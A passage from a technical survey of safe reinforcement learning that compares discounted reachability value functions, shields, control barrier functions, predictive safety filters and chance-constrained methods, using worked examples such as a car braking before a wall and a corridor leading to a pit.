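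A positive V_γ therefore proves that failure is unavoidable from a state, but a negative one doesn't prove that the state is safe. A safety method should instead err towards treating safe states as unsafe. Hsu and colleagues point out that their discounted equation for reaching a goal while avoiding failure does err on the cautious side.

A corridor shows how large the error can be. Suppose the agent enters a one-way corridor where the margin is −1, and after ten steps it unavoidably falls into a pit where the margin is +1 for ever. The true value is +1 all along the corridor. In the discounted equation, each step back from the pit gives V_γ(s) = −(1 − γ) + γV_γ(s′), so the height of the value above −1 shrinks by the factor γ. At the entrance this leaves

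V_γ = −1 + 2γ¹⁰,

which is −0.30 at γ = 0.9 and +0.81 at γ = 0.99. With the lower discount factor, an agent that trusts the sign will walk in.

With a higher γ, the problem still occurs, but only when the pit is further away. At γ = 0.9 the entrance looks safe if the pit is seven or more steps ahead. At γ = 0.99 it looks safe if the pit is 69 or more steps ahead, which is 1.4 seconds for a robot that acts 50 times a second. Halving an error in the value also takes about 7 full updates at γ = 0.9 and 69 at γ = 0.99, so learning slows in proportion to the increase in distance. Practitioners usually start with a low γ and raise it toward one during training.

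The size of the margins also matters, although only their sign defines the failure set. If the pit had a margin of +0.1 instead of +1, the entrance would look safe at γ = 0.99 when the pit was ten steps away. Large negative margins on the way to a failure have the same effect. The car that is 35 m from the wall at 20 m/s cannot stop in time, and its true value is +5. With ten decisions a second and full braking, its discounted value is about −21 at γ = 0.9 and −0.04 at γ = 0.99. It looks safe at both settings because the large negative margins during the first seconds of braking outweigh the collision at the end.

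### Minimum discounted reward

Akametalu and colleagues had proposed a different discount a year before Fisac's paper. In the sign convention used here, if no margin is ever below −L, their value is

Z(s) = −L + min over π of max over t of γᵗ (g(sₜ) + L).

Adding L makes every margin non-negative before the discount applies, so later moments always count for less. The formulation is called minimum discounted reward because the original paper uses the opposite sign convention. In the corridor, with L = 1, the formulation again gives −1 + 2γ¹⁰. The discount pulls every future margin down toward −L, so this formulation is also optimistic in general.

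Their paper also shows how to compensate. If the worst moment comes at most T steps ahead, every doomed state has Z above −L(1 − γᵀ), so a designer can accept only states at or below that threshold. For the corridor at γ = 0.9 and T = 10, the threshold is −0.65, and the test correctly rejects the entrance, at −0.30. But it also rejects a safe state where the margin stays at −0.5 forever. The test also requires a reliable bound on T, which is hard to obtain for a complicated robot.

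The team tested this on a point mass that has to stay inside a box of positions and speeds, where the exact safe set is known. The zero threshold and the strict threshold gave boundaries on either side of the exact boundary, and both moved closer to it as the discounting was weakened. When the iteration started from zero, it came within 0.0003 of the solution it reached from the usual start. Because the iteration can start anywhere, the team could also solve the problem on a coarse grid and use the result as the starting point on a finer grid. This cut the time from 1.1 to 0.24 seconds on their largest two-dimensional grid, but saved less than 1% of the time on the larger three-dimensional grid. Contraction therefore did little to help grids handle larger problems, and its main benefit was to make learning possible.

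### Half of the doomed states missed

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how well the discounted equation works on a simulated Unitree G1 in *λ-Reachability*. They pushed the robot or sent obstacles toward it while a trained walking policy controlled it, and trained networks to predict the worst future margin. In this experiment, a state is doomed if that particular policy will fail from it.

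The network trained with Fisac's equation classed 49% of doomed states as safe on flat ground, and 60% both on rough ground and with moving obstacles. On average, it gave only about 22% of the warning time available between the start of a run and the failure. The discount factor rose from 0.9 to 0.99 during training.

Their alternative looks further ahead in each update. It draws a random number of steps n, with mean 1/(1 − λ), and takes the highest margin the robot met in those steps. It also includes the network's estimate for the final state, but only with probability δⁿ. The team proved that the update is a contraction for any δ below one, and that its solution approaches the true value as λ approaches one. With λ and δ both at 0.99, the share of doomed states classed as safe fell to 0.2% on flat ground, 6.5% on rough ground and 6.1% with moving obstacles.

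Chen and colleagues attribute the baseline's failure to its one-step updates, which carry information about a fall back only one step at a time. The optimism of the discounted equation is another possible cause, and their results help separate the two. At λ = 0 their equation reduces to Fisac's with γ = δ. They call this the undiscounted case, but the factor δ remains. With this setting, the network missed 47% of doomed states on flat ground, much like the baseline. At λ = 0.95 it missed only 0.4%. By direct calculation, that change in λ reduces the optimism only modestly, since the corridor's entrance begins to look safe when the pit is about 90 steps away instead of 69. Slow learning within the 2,000 training steps was therefore probably the larger cause.

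The proof also shows that the new value never exceeds the true one. It is still optimistic at any λ below one, but less so. On a real G1, the network missed 20% of doomed states when people pushed the robot and 31% when they threw balls at it, compared with 45% and 72% for Fisac's equation. A network trained directly on the recorded outcomes missed 20% after pushes and 23% with the balls. Much of the remaining error thus seems to come from the difference between simulation and reality. All these figures assume that a robot still safe at the end of a recorded run would have stayed safe.

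### Discounting the margin itself

The sign error disappears if the discount multiplies the margin directly:

V_γ(s) = min over π of max over t of γᵗ g(sₜ), which satisfies V_γ(s) = max{ g(s), γ min over a of V_γ(s′) }.

Since γᵗ is positive, γᵗg(sₜ) has the same sign as g(sₜ), however far ahead the failure lies. The entrance to the corridor now has the value γ¹⁰, which is +0.35 at γ = 0.9 and +0.90 at γ = 0.99, both correctly positive. The update is also a contraction, because it multiplies the next value by γ.

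Akametalu and colleagues considered this formula in 2018 and rejected it. Multiplying a negative margin by γᵗ raises it toward zero, so on a safe path, later moments count for more than earlier ones. A discount is meant to make later moments count for less, so they added L before applying it.

*Robust Control Barrier-Value Functions for Safety-Critical Control* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2021) multiplies the margin by a positive weight for another purpose. The weight grows with time, as e^(ct) with c ≥ 0, over a fixed horizon. It preserves the safe set because multiplying a margin by a positive number doesn't change its sign, so a path's margins are all zero or negative after weighting exactly when they were before. The sign of the value therefore identifies the states from which the agent can stay safe until the horizon, whatever c is.

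Under the ordinary safety value, when the present moment is the worst one, the best policy never lets the agent come closer to the failure set. The growing weight lets the agent approach at a speed of up to c times the remaining distance. With c = 0.5 per second, an agent 10 m from an obstacle may approach it at up to 5 m/s, and an agent 2 m away at up to 1 m/s. In a test with a point mass, the policy with c = 0.5 reached its goal, while those with c = 0 and c = 0.2 stayed safe but did not reach it. This speed limit connects the safety value with control barrier functions, which also limit how fast an agent may approach danger. However, a growing weight does not help value learning, because the Bellman equation then multiplies the next value by a number greater than one, so errors can grow instead of shrinking. Choi and colleagues did not need a contraction, because they worked backward on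 a grid from a known value at the horizon.

In July 2026, El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues introduced the version for learning in *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function*. They present it as Choi's value function, but their exponent has the opposite sign, so their weight, e^(−λt), decays. Each update follows the system for a short interval σ, checks the margins along the way, and multiplies the value at the end by e^(−λσ). They proved that this update is a contraction, that the decaying-weight value function is its only fixed point, and that the same function solves the corresponding Hamilton-Jacobi equation. They also proved that the computed solution converges to the exact one as the simulation steps shrink and the candidate controls become more closely spaced.

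The proof does not cover neural networks, because fitting a network to the updated values adds error and the combined procedure need not be a contraction. The two test problems were small enough to solve on a grid for comparison. In the first, a point mass has to reach a target. The learned values came close to the grid's, but the point mass can reach the target from everywhere, so there was no boundary to check. In the second, a car with constant speed and limited steering has to avoid a round obstacle. The boundary of the learned safe set closely matched the one from an undiscounted grid solution.

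### Zero on the safe side

Over an infinite horizon, the decaying weight gives every safe state the value 0. For example, if a policy keeps the margin at −1 forever, the weighted margins are −1, −γ, −γ² and so on. These rise toward zero, and the value is their upper limit, which is zero. The value is therefore the same for a car parked in an empty field and a car that can only just stop before the wall.

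The sign is still correct, since doomed states are positive and safe states are not, but the value no longer measures how safe a state is. It also gives the agent no gradient to follow away from danger until the agent is already doomed. One of the definitions in the paper by El-Hajj and colleagues includes states with value zero in the reachable set, so over an infinite horizon the set would contain every state. Their formal proposition avoids this by using a strict inequality.

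A learned value is never exactly zero, so a designer has to set the threshold slightly above zero to avoid marking many safe states as doomed. Failures far in the future can then fall below the threshold and be missed. With their decay rate of one per second, a failure five seconds ahead with a margin of 1 has a value of 0.007. If the network's errors are about 0.01, it cannot reliably tell that state from a safe one. The network's limited precision therefore reintroduces the optimism that the new discount removed from the equation. Their obstacle experiment barely tests this problem, because its speed and steering limits put every doomed state within about a second of the collision.

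The table compares the corridor's entrance with a state where the margin stays at −1 forever. The growing weight is γ⁻ᵗ, applied over a ten-step horizon.

| Formulation | Corridor, γ = 0.9 | Corridor, γ = 0.99 | Safe for ever | Contraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undiscounted | +1 | +1 | −1 | No |
| Fisac and colleagues; Akametalu and colleagues | −0.30 | +0.81 | −1 | Yes |
| Growing weight (Choi and colleagues) | +2.87 | +1.11 | −1 | No |
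| Decaying weight (El-Hajj and colleagues) | +0.35 | +0.90 | 0 | Yes |

A finite horizon restores only a little of the margin, because the margin's weight decays with each step. After 100 steps at γ = 0.9, a constant margin of −1 has become −0.00003.

### A single value for task and safety

Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, built the safety value into the task's own value function in October 2026. Their agent learns two functions together. S(s, a) is the discounted safety value of the current policy after action a. The joint value Q is the expected reward with a cap that depends on S. Leaving out chance and disturbances, and with the signs converted, it satisfies

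Q(s, a) = (1 − γ) min{ r, −g(s) } + γ min{ r + max over a′ of Q(s′, a′), −S(s, a) }.

The agent picks the action with the highest Q. If an action leads to failure, S is high and the cap is low, so extra reward cannot make the action attractive. Since the cap compares reward with distance from danger, the designer has to scale the margin to match the rewards.

The proof is complicated because the two functions depend on each other. The update for S is a contraction if the policy is fixed, and so is the update for Q if S is fixed. But a tiny change in Q can switch the best action from left to right, which makes S jump. Rao and colleagues therefore update S with much larger steps than Q, so that the safety estimate keeps up with the policy. They proved that, with finitely many states and actions, S and Q converge to a set of solutions that maximize reward subject to safety.

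But their safety value uses Fisac's discount, so its sign is reliable only in the limit as γ approaches one. At γ = 0.9, S is −0.30 at the entrance to the doomed corridor, so the cap is +0.30 and the joint value can still be positive there. In simulated control tasks with adversarial disturbances, their neural-network version had close to zero safety violations after training. The convergence proof doesn't cover neural networks, so this result doesn't guarantee safety on other tasks.

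## Shields, barrier functions and safety filters that override actions

A mechanism separate from the learner can also enforce safety. It checks each action the agent proposes and sends the environment either that action or a safe replacement. Researchers have combined such mechanisms with reinforcement learning since about 2015. The main types are shields, control barrier functions and predictive filters.

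### Shields

Junges, Jansen and colleagues (2015), in *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning for MDPs*, considered a robot that crosses a grid while a janitor moves at random. The designers know how both of them move, but not how much fuel each surface uses, so the robot has to learn this by driving. Before the robot starts, a solver picks a list of permitted actions for each state, so that the probability of a collision stays below a limit, such as 10%, whichever permitted actions the robot takes. The robot then uses ordinary Q-learning, restricted to those actions, to learn which route uses the least fuel.

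When the limit on the probability of failure is above zero, the lists cannot allow every safe policy without also allowing unsafe ones. In one example with a 30% limit, an agent can safely take either action a in the first state or action c in the second, but taking both gives a 36% probability of failure. The number of such conflicts can grow exponentially with the number of states, so the team computes one set of lists after another and lets the agent learn within each. In their largest test, with 1,495 states, the best policy had a cost of 163.1 after the first set and 78.2 after the seventh, compared with an optimal cost of 72.9.

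With a limit of zero, the conflicts disappear. An action is then safe exactly when every state it can lead to is in the safe set, so each state has a single largest list of permitted actions. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) computes these lists from two small finite-state machines. One encodes the safety rule, and the other is an abstraction, a coarse model of everything the environment might do. The two define a game in which the environment picks any event that the abstraction allows and the agent picks an action. The algorithm removes every state from which the environment can force a violation, and the shield permits an action only if it is certain to lead to one of the remaining states.

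Their example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. When the valve is open, 1 to 2 litres flow in each second. Up to 1 litre flows out each second, whether the valve is open or closed. To limit wear, the valve has to keep each setting for at least three seconds. The tank must neither overflow nor run dry. The shield forbids opening the valve above level 93, because three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres and the level has to stay below 100. It also keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4, because up to 3 litres can drain before the valve can reopen. The game behind these rules has 602 states. The agent learns how to save energy, which is not part of the shield's rules.

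A shield can offer the agent only permitted actions, or it can replace a forbidden action after the agent chooses it. In the team's experiments, a shielded car in a simple driving simulation never crashed, while an unshielded one was still crashing at the end of training. On the water tank, shielded agents found the best policy much sooner than unshielded ones. The guarantee holds only if the abstraction is accurate. If the pump delivered 3 litres a second, more than the abstraction assumes, the tank could still flood. Shields also suit small problems best, because the work of constructing one grows exponentially with the number of discrete states, as Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) point out in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*.

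### Control barrier functions

For continuous motion, Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, developed a method with cars in mind. It needs a function h(s) that is negative or zero in the region where the agent should stay. In the sign convention used here, the agent's actions must satisfy

dh/dt ≤ −α h(s), with α > 0.

Inside the region, the remaining slack is −h, and the agent may reduce it at a rate of at most α times its current value. At the boundary, h is zero and may not increase. The condition implies h(t) ≤ h(0)e^(−αt), so an agent that starts inside the region stays there.

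At each step a computer finds the permitted action closest to the one the task policy proposed:

minimize ‖a − a_task‖² subject to dh/dt ≤ −α h(s).

If the action enters the equations of motion linearly, as forces usually do, this is a quadratic program, which a computer can solve within one control step.

For the car that can brake at 5 m/s², h can be the safety value v²/10 − d, where v is the speed and d is the distance to the wall. Its rate of change is v(1 + a/5), where a is the acceleration, and the filter requires this rate to be at most −αh. At 20 m/s and 60 m from the wall, h is −20. With α = 0.5 per second the condition becomes 20(1 + a/5) ≤ 10, so the car has to brake at 2.5 m/s² or more. If the task policy proposes to accelerate, the filter changes the action to a = −2.5 m/s². With α = 1 the car may hold its speed, and with α = 2 it may accelerate. At the same speed but 40 m from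 the wall, h is 0, so only full braking satisfies the condition, whatever α is. A smaller α therefore makes the filter intervene earlier and more gently.

Finding h is the difficult part. Distance alone does not work for this car, because −d rises at the rate v, which the brake does not change immediately, so the condition would not depend on the action. The overview *Control Barrier Functions* (2019) covers such cases, as well as limits on what the motors and brakes can deliver. Krasowski and colleagues note that the effort of constructing a barrier function can grow exponentially with the number of state variables.

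A safety filter can also keep an agent safe but prevent it from ever reaching its goal. *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria* (2020) describes this problem. Suppose a robot's task policy always heads straight for a goal behind a long wall. The filter cancels the motion toward the wall but leaves the motion along it, so the robot slides to the point opposite the goal and stays there.

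### Predictive filters

A predictive filter checks each action the agent proposes by predicting the state that would follow and searching for a backup plan from there. A backup plan is a sequence of actions that avoids failure and ends somewhere known to be safe, such as at a standstill. If the filter finds one, the agent takes the proposed action and the filter stores the plan. Otherwise the filter modifies the action, and if nothing better is available, the agent follows the plan from the previous step. As long as the model is right, the agent always has a backup plan. *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2018) presents a predictive filter that works with any learning algorithm.

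Suppose the car makes ten decisions a second and is travelling at 20 m/s, 43 m from the wall. Holding its speed for one more step would bring it to 41 m, where full braking can still stop it in time, so the filter allows it. At 41 m, the same action would bring it to 39 m, where even full braking could not stop it before the wall, so the filter makes the car brake.

The plan must also be long enough for the car to reach a standstill. This car needs four seconds to stop from 20 m/s, so a filter that plans only three seconds ahead would find no valid plan and reject that speed even on an empty road.

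Small errors in the model can leave the filter without a plan. In *Predictive control barrier functions*, Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021) added a second optimization problem with softened constraints. This problem always has a solution, which steers the system back to states where the original filter works. The filter's search for a plan must also finish within one control step. A learned fallback policy can replace this search, so that the filter only has to simulate one plan.

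### The objection to filters

Many researchers have assumed that filters reduce performance. One worry is chattering, in which a policy keeps steering a robot toward a wall, the filter keeps turning it away, and the robot wobbles along the boundary. Another is that a filter restricts exploration, so the agent never discovers the best behavior.

*Turning Safety into Competence* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of adding a safety filter only after training. In its experiments, simulated four-legged robots play a game in which an attacker tries to reach a line and a defender tries to stop it. A robot loses at once if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. Adding a learned filter to a finished PPO-Lagrangian policy raised its share of violation-free games from 68% to 76% but reduced its win rate from 63% to 50%. For a policy trained by ending each episode at the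 first violation, the filter reduced the win rate from 68% to 46% without improving safety. Wu and colleagues attribute these results to policies that keep proposing unsafe actions and so keep triggering the filter. In a symmetric version of the game, where both robots attack, the filter changed win rates by at most 7.4 percentage points and sometimes raised them.

Theory gives only a weak limit on how much return is lost when a filter is added after training. *Predictive Safety Filter for Multi-Modal Learned Policies* (2026) bounds the loss by √2 · γε√δ/(1 − γ)², where δ limits the divergence between the filtered and the original policy and ε is the largest absolute advantage of any action. The factor in front of ε is the same as in the bound for CPO, so this bound is just as weak. If the policy draws from a continuous range of actions and the filter maps many of them to a single action,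 the divergence is infinite and the bound no longer limits the loss.

### The separation theorem

Oh and colleagues replied to the objection in October 2025 with a proof that training under the right filter does not reduce performance in the long run. They compare two decision processes. In the safety-critical one, the agent maximizes expected return subject to an almost-sure constraint. It starts in the safe set and may take only safe actions, which are those whose possible next states all lie in the safe set.

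In the filtered process the agent may propose anything, but a filter φ changes the proposal before it takes effect. The agent receives the reward r(s, φ(s, a)), and the next state follows from φ(s, a). To the agent, the filter is simply part of the world. A filter is perfect if, in every state of the safe set,

- φ(s, a) is a safe action, whatever a is, and
- φ(s, a) = a whenever a is already safe.

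The theorem covers safety, convergence and optimality. The agent stays in the safe set throughout training because the filter lets only safe actions through. The filtered process is itself an ordinary Markov decision process with bounded rewards, so any algorithm that converges on such processes also converges on this one. If a policy comes within ε of the best return in the filtered process, then running it through the same filter comes within ε of the best return that any safe policy can achieve.

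The proof of optimality compares two Bellman equations:

filtered: V(s) = max over all a of { r(s, φ(s, a)) + γE[V(s′)] }

safety-critical: V(s) = max over safe a of { r(s, a) + γE[V(s′)] }

The action φ(s, a) is always safe, and it equals a whenever a is safe. So as a ranges over all actions, φ(s, a) ranges over exactly the safe ones, and the two maxima are equal. Both equations are contractions with a single solution, so the best values agree in every state of the safe set.

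Suppose accelerating is unsafe at some point on the road, holding speed is worth 4 points and braking is worth 1. If the filter replaces acceleration with braking, then proposing to accelerate, hold speed or brake is worth 1, 4 or 1 points, respectively. If it replaces acceleration with holding speed, the values are 4, 4 and 1. The best value is 4 either way, so the choice of replacement doesn't change the optimum, though it can affect how fast the agent finds it.

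Alshiekh and colleagues had already argued that learning algorithms still converge when the shield counts as part of the environment. Oh and colleagues added the largest safe set, which makes the result optimal among all safe policies, not just those a particular shield allows. Wu and colleagues have since extended the theorem to two-player games, showing that if both players use perfect filters, an equilibrium of the filtered game is also an equilibrium among safe policies. This extension gives no guarantee against an opponent willing to play dangerously.

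### Zero violations in Safety Gymnasium

Oh and colleagues tested the idea with a simulated car on the Goal and Circle tasks. The car had to stay inside a square wall in both tasks and also avoid four pillars in Goal. They trained a fallback policy and a safety value, then used them to build two filters. The value-based filter relies on the learned safety value. The rollout-based filter simulates the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback policy, and accepts the action if the car comes to a stop without a violation.

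With the rollout filter, the car committed no violations in five training runs per task, each 100,000 steps long on Goal and 150,000 on Circle. The value-based filter allowed some violations, but fewer than either CPO or soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm that the team ran unfiltered, ending each episode at the first violation. Final returns under both filters matched or exceeded those of both baselines. On Circle, the car with the rollout filter learned fastest and ended with the highest return, probably because the filter kept it from wasting time on crashes.

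The comparison leaves out the training that the filter required. The team trained the fallback policy for 2 million steps, 20 times as many as for Goal. Nothing protected the simulated car during that stage, so "zero violations during training" describes only the second stage. The extra training may be worthwhile, since one filter can serve many tasks if the car and the obstacles stay the same. SAC is a fairer baseline than CPO, whose network had 64 units per layer while the others had 256.

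The experiments support the safety claim more directly than the optimality claim. Nobody knows the best safe return on these tasks, so matching the baselines does not show that the agent reached it. The rollout filter is also imperfect, because it rejects a safe action whenever its own fallback policy fails to stop the car in time. The two filters led to different returns on Circle, whereas two perfect filters would lead to the same return in the limit.

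### Why learning can stall

The theorem does not cover how long training takes, and it guarantees convergence only for algorithms that already have a convergence guarantee. Q-learning with a table of values has one, provided the agent keeps trying every action. Most neural-network training has no comparable proof.

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) study filters that replace an unsafe action with the nearest safe one. Suppose a car must brake at 2.5 m/s² or more, and the best choice is 4. The filter turns proposals to accelerate, coast or brake gently into braking at 2.5, so they all earn the same return. If a network currently proposes coasting, changing the proposal slightly doesn't change the return, so there is no gradient to follow toward 4. The team calls this action aliasing. In an illustration with a simulated quadrotor,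 the policy still proposed unsafe actions after 50 updates, and the corrected actions missed the best safe one. The team also proves that the optimum is unaffected, so the only difficulty is reaching it.

The usual remedy is to subtract from the reward a penalty that grows with the size of the correction, which restores a gradient toward the safe actions. This need not lower the best achievable return, because a policy that proposes the best safe action incurs no penalty. However, a policy that explores at random around that action does incur penalties, and may learn to stay farther from the boundary.

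The evidence on penalties is mixed. Krasowski and colleagues compared filters on a pendulum and a simulated quadrotor, using five learning algorithms with ten runs each. Every filter kept the system safe, and penalties improved training. But in one of the grid worlds that Alshiekh and colleagues tested, agents with penalties settled on a suboptimal path. The only agent to find the best path received no penalties. It ranked three actions, and the shield took the first safe one.

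In the benchmark by Krasowski and colleagues, replacing an unsafe action with a random safe one was the most successful correction on average. Perhaps this helps because it exposes the agent to actions it would not have tried, whereas projection always returns a point on the boundary of the safe set.

Researchers also disagree about whether the agent should learn from the action it proposed or the one that was executed. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends the executed action, because otherwise the agent credits outcomes to actions that never took place. Oh and colleagues use the proposed action, which is consistent with treating the filter as part of the world. Their choice is one reason the filter has to stay on after training. The agent may have learned to accelerate toward a wall because the filter always replaced acceleration with braking.

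### A filter that is too cautious

In practice, filters block some safe actions. Krasowski and colleagues point out that a method can verify only a subset of the safe actions. Alshiekh's shield forbids only actions that are unsafe under its abstraction of the environment. If the tank's inflow never actually exceeded 1.5 litres a second, for example, the valve could safely open at level 94, but the shield would still forbid it.

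An agent with such a filter can still learn the best policy that the filter allows, but this may be much worse than the best safe policy. The loss need not be proportional to the excess caution. A car whose filter makes it brake slightly too early loses only a fraction of a second. A robot 1.6 m wide can pass through a 2 m gap with a margin of 10 cm on each side, but not with a margin of 30 cm. If the robot can reach the goal only through the gap, the extra 20 cm makes the task impossible, and more training does not help because the filter never lets the agent try the gap.

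### A filter that is sometimes wrong

If a filter approves unsafe actions, the guarantee of safe learning fails. If it lets through one dangerous action in 10,000, an agent that proposes dangerous actions in a tenth of 150,000 training steps will enter a doomed state 1.5 times on average. The true figure can be higher, because training does not sample the filter's errors at random. When the filter wrongly approves a short cut that increases reward, the agent learns to take it more often, unless the resulting failures reduce its reward enough to outweigh the gain. *FAITH* (2026) trains the filter and the task policy as separate modules and leaves safety out of the task reward. This keeps the two goals from competing, but it also gives the task policy little incentive to avoid unsafe actions that the filter wrongly approves.

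The learned filter that Wu and colleagues tested did not prevent every violation. In symmetric games, robots trained with the filter from the start won 76.5%, more than any of the eight alternatives, but committed a violation in 10%. Against a human opponent, a real robot stayed safe in eight of ten trials as attacker and nine of ten as defender. The strongest baseline stayed safe in six and eight respectively, excluding a CPO defender that avoided every violation by not contesting the human at all. Wu and colleagues leave open what can be proved about performance when the filter makes mistakes.

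## Limits on the probability of failure

A filter that misses one dangerous action in 10,000 makes failures rare but does not rule them out, and failures that are rare per step can be common per run. If an agent that has stayed safe so far has a 0.1% chance of failing at each step, it completes 1,000 steps safely with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, so about 63% of runs contain a failure. A robot that acts 50 times a second takes 1,000 steps in 20 seconds.

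The probability that a run ever enters the failure set is at most the sum of the probabilities of being in it at each step (the union bound). A designer can therefore limit the failure probability of a 1,000-step run to 1% by keeping the probability of being in the failure set at or below 0.001% at each step. The bound is nearly exact when failures at different steps are independent, but the per-step limit is stricter than necessary when failures cluster in a few runs.

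### Counting failed steps

A learner can estimate the failure probability by counting failed runs, but the count doesn't show how to change the policy to lower it. Paternain, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues (2019), in *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods*, replaced the chance constraint with one that standard algorithms can handle. Instead of requiring that all steps from 0 to T are safe with probability 1 − δ, they required

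(1/(T + 1)) Σ P(sₜ is outside the failure set) ≥ 1 − δ/(T + 1).

The left-hand side is the average share of safe steps. If the right-hand side were just 1 − δ, a 1% limit over 1,000 steps would allow ten failed steps in every run. The added slack lowers this limit to an average of 0.01 failed steps per run, which makes this an expected-cost constraint with a budget of δ.

For runs of fixed length, any policy that meets the new constraint also meets the original one, by the union bound. But the new constraint excludes some acceptable policies and may exclude all of them. By the theorem, a solution exists if some policy fails in at most δ/(T + 1) of runs, which is 0.001% here.

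For tasks without a fixed end, the team discounts later steps, and the guarantee holds only up to a chosen time T₀. The limit on discounted failed steps is γ^(T₀)δ. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 1%, this limit is 0.0037 for 100 steps but 0.0000004 for 1,000. The second value is too small to distinguish from zero with any practical number of sampled runs.

In their test, a point had to cross a square room to a goal past five obstacles, avoiding each with 99.9% probability. Each obstacle had its own multiplier, which settled at 1.128 for a round obstacle in the middle and 2.835 for a rectangle near the goal. When the team fixed all the multipliers at the lower value, the agent missed the safety target. When they fixed them all at the higher value, it was safe but earned less reward. The adjusted multipliers did better on both safety and reward, and the average safety for every obstacle reached the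 target after about 10,000 of 40,000 training iterations. The team checked each policy with 500 runs, which is too few to confirm a failure rate of 0.1%.

### A gradient for the probability itself

Four years later, Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2023), in *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, removed the need for the substitute. Let G be 1 if every step of a run is safe and 0 otherwise. The probability of a safe run is the average of G, and its gradient is

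∇P(safe run) = E[ G · Σ ∇ log π(aₜ|sₜ) ].

The term ∇ log π(aₜ|sₜ) is the change to the policy's parameters that makes action aₜ more likely. The update makes every action in a safe run more likely but does nothing after an unsafe run, so an agent that at first fails on nearly every run learns very little about safety.

An improved version replaces G at each step with the estimated probability that the run stays safe until the end, or with zero if the run has already failed. If a run fails at step 80, the agent can now learn from the actions before the failure. The team proved that these weights vary less from run to run than G does, but did not prove that the whole gradient also varies less.

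They also compared the best returns under the two constraints. Let R_count be the best return under the limit on failed steps and R_prob the best under the limit on failure probability. If the policy class is rich enough,

R_count ≤ R_prob ≤ R_count + λδT/(T + 1),

where λ is the optimal multiplier for the first problem. The direct constraint thus never lowers the best achievable return, and the possible gain is at most about λδ. The gain comes from policies that fail rarely but then stay in the failure set for many steps, which a limit on the count excludes.

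If the first failure ends the run, a run can contain at most one failure, so the expected number of failures equals the probability of failing. *Assured RL* (Castellano, Bazerque and Mallada, 2020) uses this fact. Limiting the expected number of failures to at most δ is then the same as imposing the chance constraint. The direct gradient can therefore raise the best return only for failures that the agent survives, such as breaking a speed limit, and not for crashes that end the run.

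The lunar lander in the 2023 experiments has a constraint of this kind. Its speed must stay below 0.9 throughout the landing, and the target is for 95% of runs to be safe. The table gives the share of safe runs for the lander, and safety and return for two navigation tasks. The last column gives the results with the improved gradient.

| Task | No constraint | Limit on failed steps | Direct gradient |
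|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar lander | 84.3% | 89.0% | 95.3% |
| Point Goal | 80.6%; 14.8 | 89.4%; 5.6 | 94.3%; 6.8 |
| Car Goal | 79.9%; 17.7 | 89.4%; 7.9 | 99.1%; 14.6 |

The original gradient reached 93.3% on the lander. The results in the middle column are puzzling, because a policy that met the tightened limit on failed steps would be safe in at least 95% of runs. Either training did not satisfy that limit or the experiment used a looser one. On Car Goal, the unconstrained agent's safety has a spread of 39.9 percentage points, which four training runs near 100% and one at zero would produce. The spread in the middle column, 29.8 points, fits nine runs near 100% and one at zero. A few training runs that failed completely may therefore account for much of the difference on that task.

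A chance constraint can also apply at every moment of a run. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Hierarchical Adaptive Chance-Constraint Safeguards*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2023) consider strict safety in every state impractical when the environment is very uncertain. They instead limit how fast the estimated probability of staying safe may fall, much as a control barrier function limits the approach to an obstacle. In the simplest case, with a target of 95%, an agent with a 99% probability of staying safe may choose an action that lowers it by up to 4 points on average, while an agent at 90% must choose one that raises it by at least 5. On two real robots, the method raised the success rate by 30% and cut safety violations by 65% compared with existing methods. Their theorem guarantees safety only in the long run, and in practice the method relies on a learned estimate of the probability.

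### Survival as part of the reward

In 2026, Milosevic, Franz and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, built the chance of failure into the return. Each step has a continuation probability

κ(s, a) = exp(−λc(s, a)),

where c is the size of the violation and λ, which is not a multiplier here, sets how severely it counts. The method multiplies both the reward and the discount factor by κ, as if the run might end at every violation. With λ = 0.2, a violation of size 1 reduces the current reward and everything after it by 18%, and one of size 10 by 86%.

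The constraint requires the agent to survive, with at least a chosen probability, until a random time whose distribution depends on the discount factor γ. With γ = 0.99, that time is 99 steps away on average. If every failure is fatal (κ = 0) and the probability of failure is 0.1% per step, the survival probability is 91%. This overstates the safety of longer runs, since 63% of runs of 1,000 steps contain a failure.

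This formulation simplifies training. Adding the survival constraint with a multiplier η has the same effect as adding η to the reward at every step, because only a surviving agent collects it. If the reward is already 1 minus effort, the 1 acts as a survival bonus, and the designer may not need a multiplier.

The team trained three simulated humanoids to walk within limits on speed, joint torque, muscle use and the force of each footfall. The gait of the most complex humanoid, which has 90 muscles, matched human measurements over 62.9% of the walking cycle, compared with 64.6% for an earlier method designed for this task. The new method reached its best result after 21 million steps, while the earlier one took 90 million. These results are stronger evidence of efficient training than of safety, since the score measures how natural the gait looks.

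On eight Safety Gymnasium tasks with the usual cost limit of 25, the method offered the best overall balance between reward and cost, but it did not meet the limit on every task. On Point Goal, neither of its two versions met the limit after a million steps. One did after three million, with an average cost of 23.3. On Car Button, that version either exceeded the limit or lost most of its reward. One reason is that the survival probability is almost the same for runs with high costs and runs with much higher costs. With λ = 0.2, a run with a total cost of 25 survives with probability 0.7%, so raising the cost to 250 can barely lower that probability. Milosevic and colleagues proved that the survival probability can stay fixed while the expected cost grows without bound. They also state that the method gives no hard guarantee for individual states or actions.

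### Carrying the budget in the state

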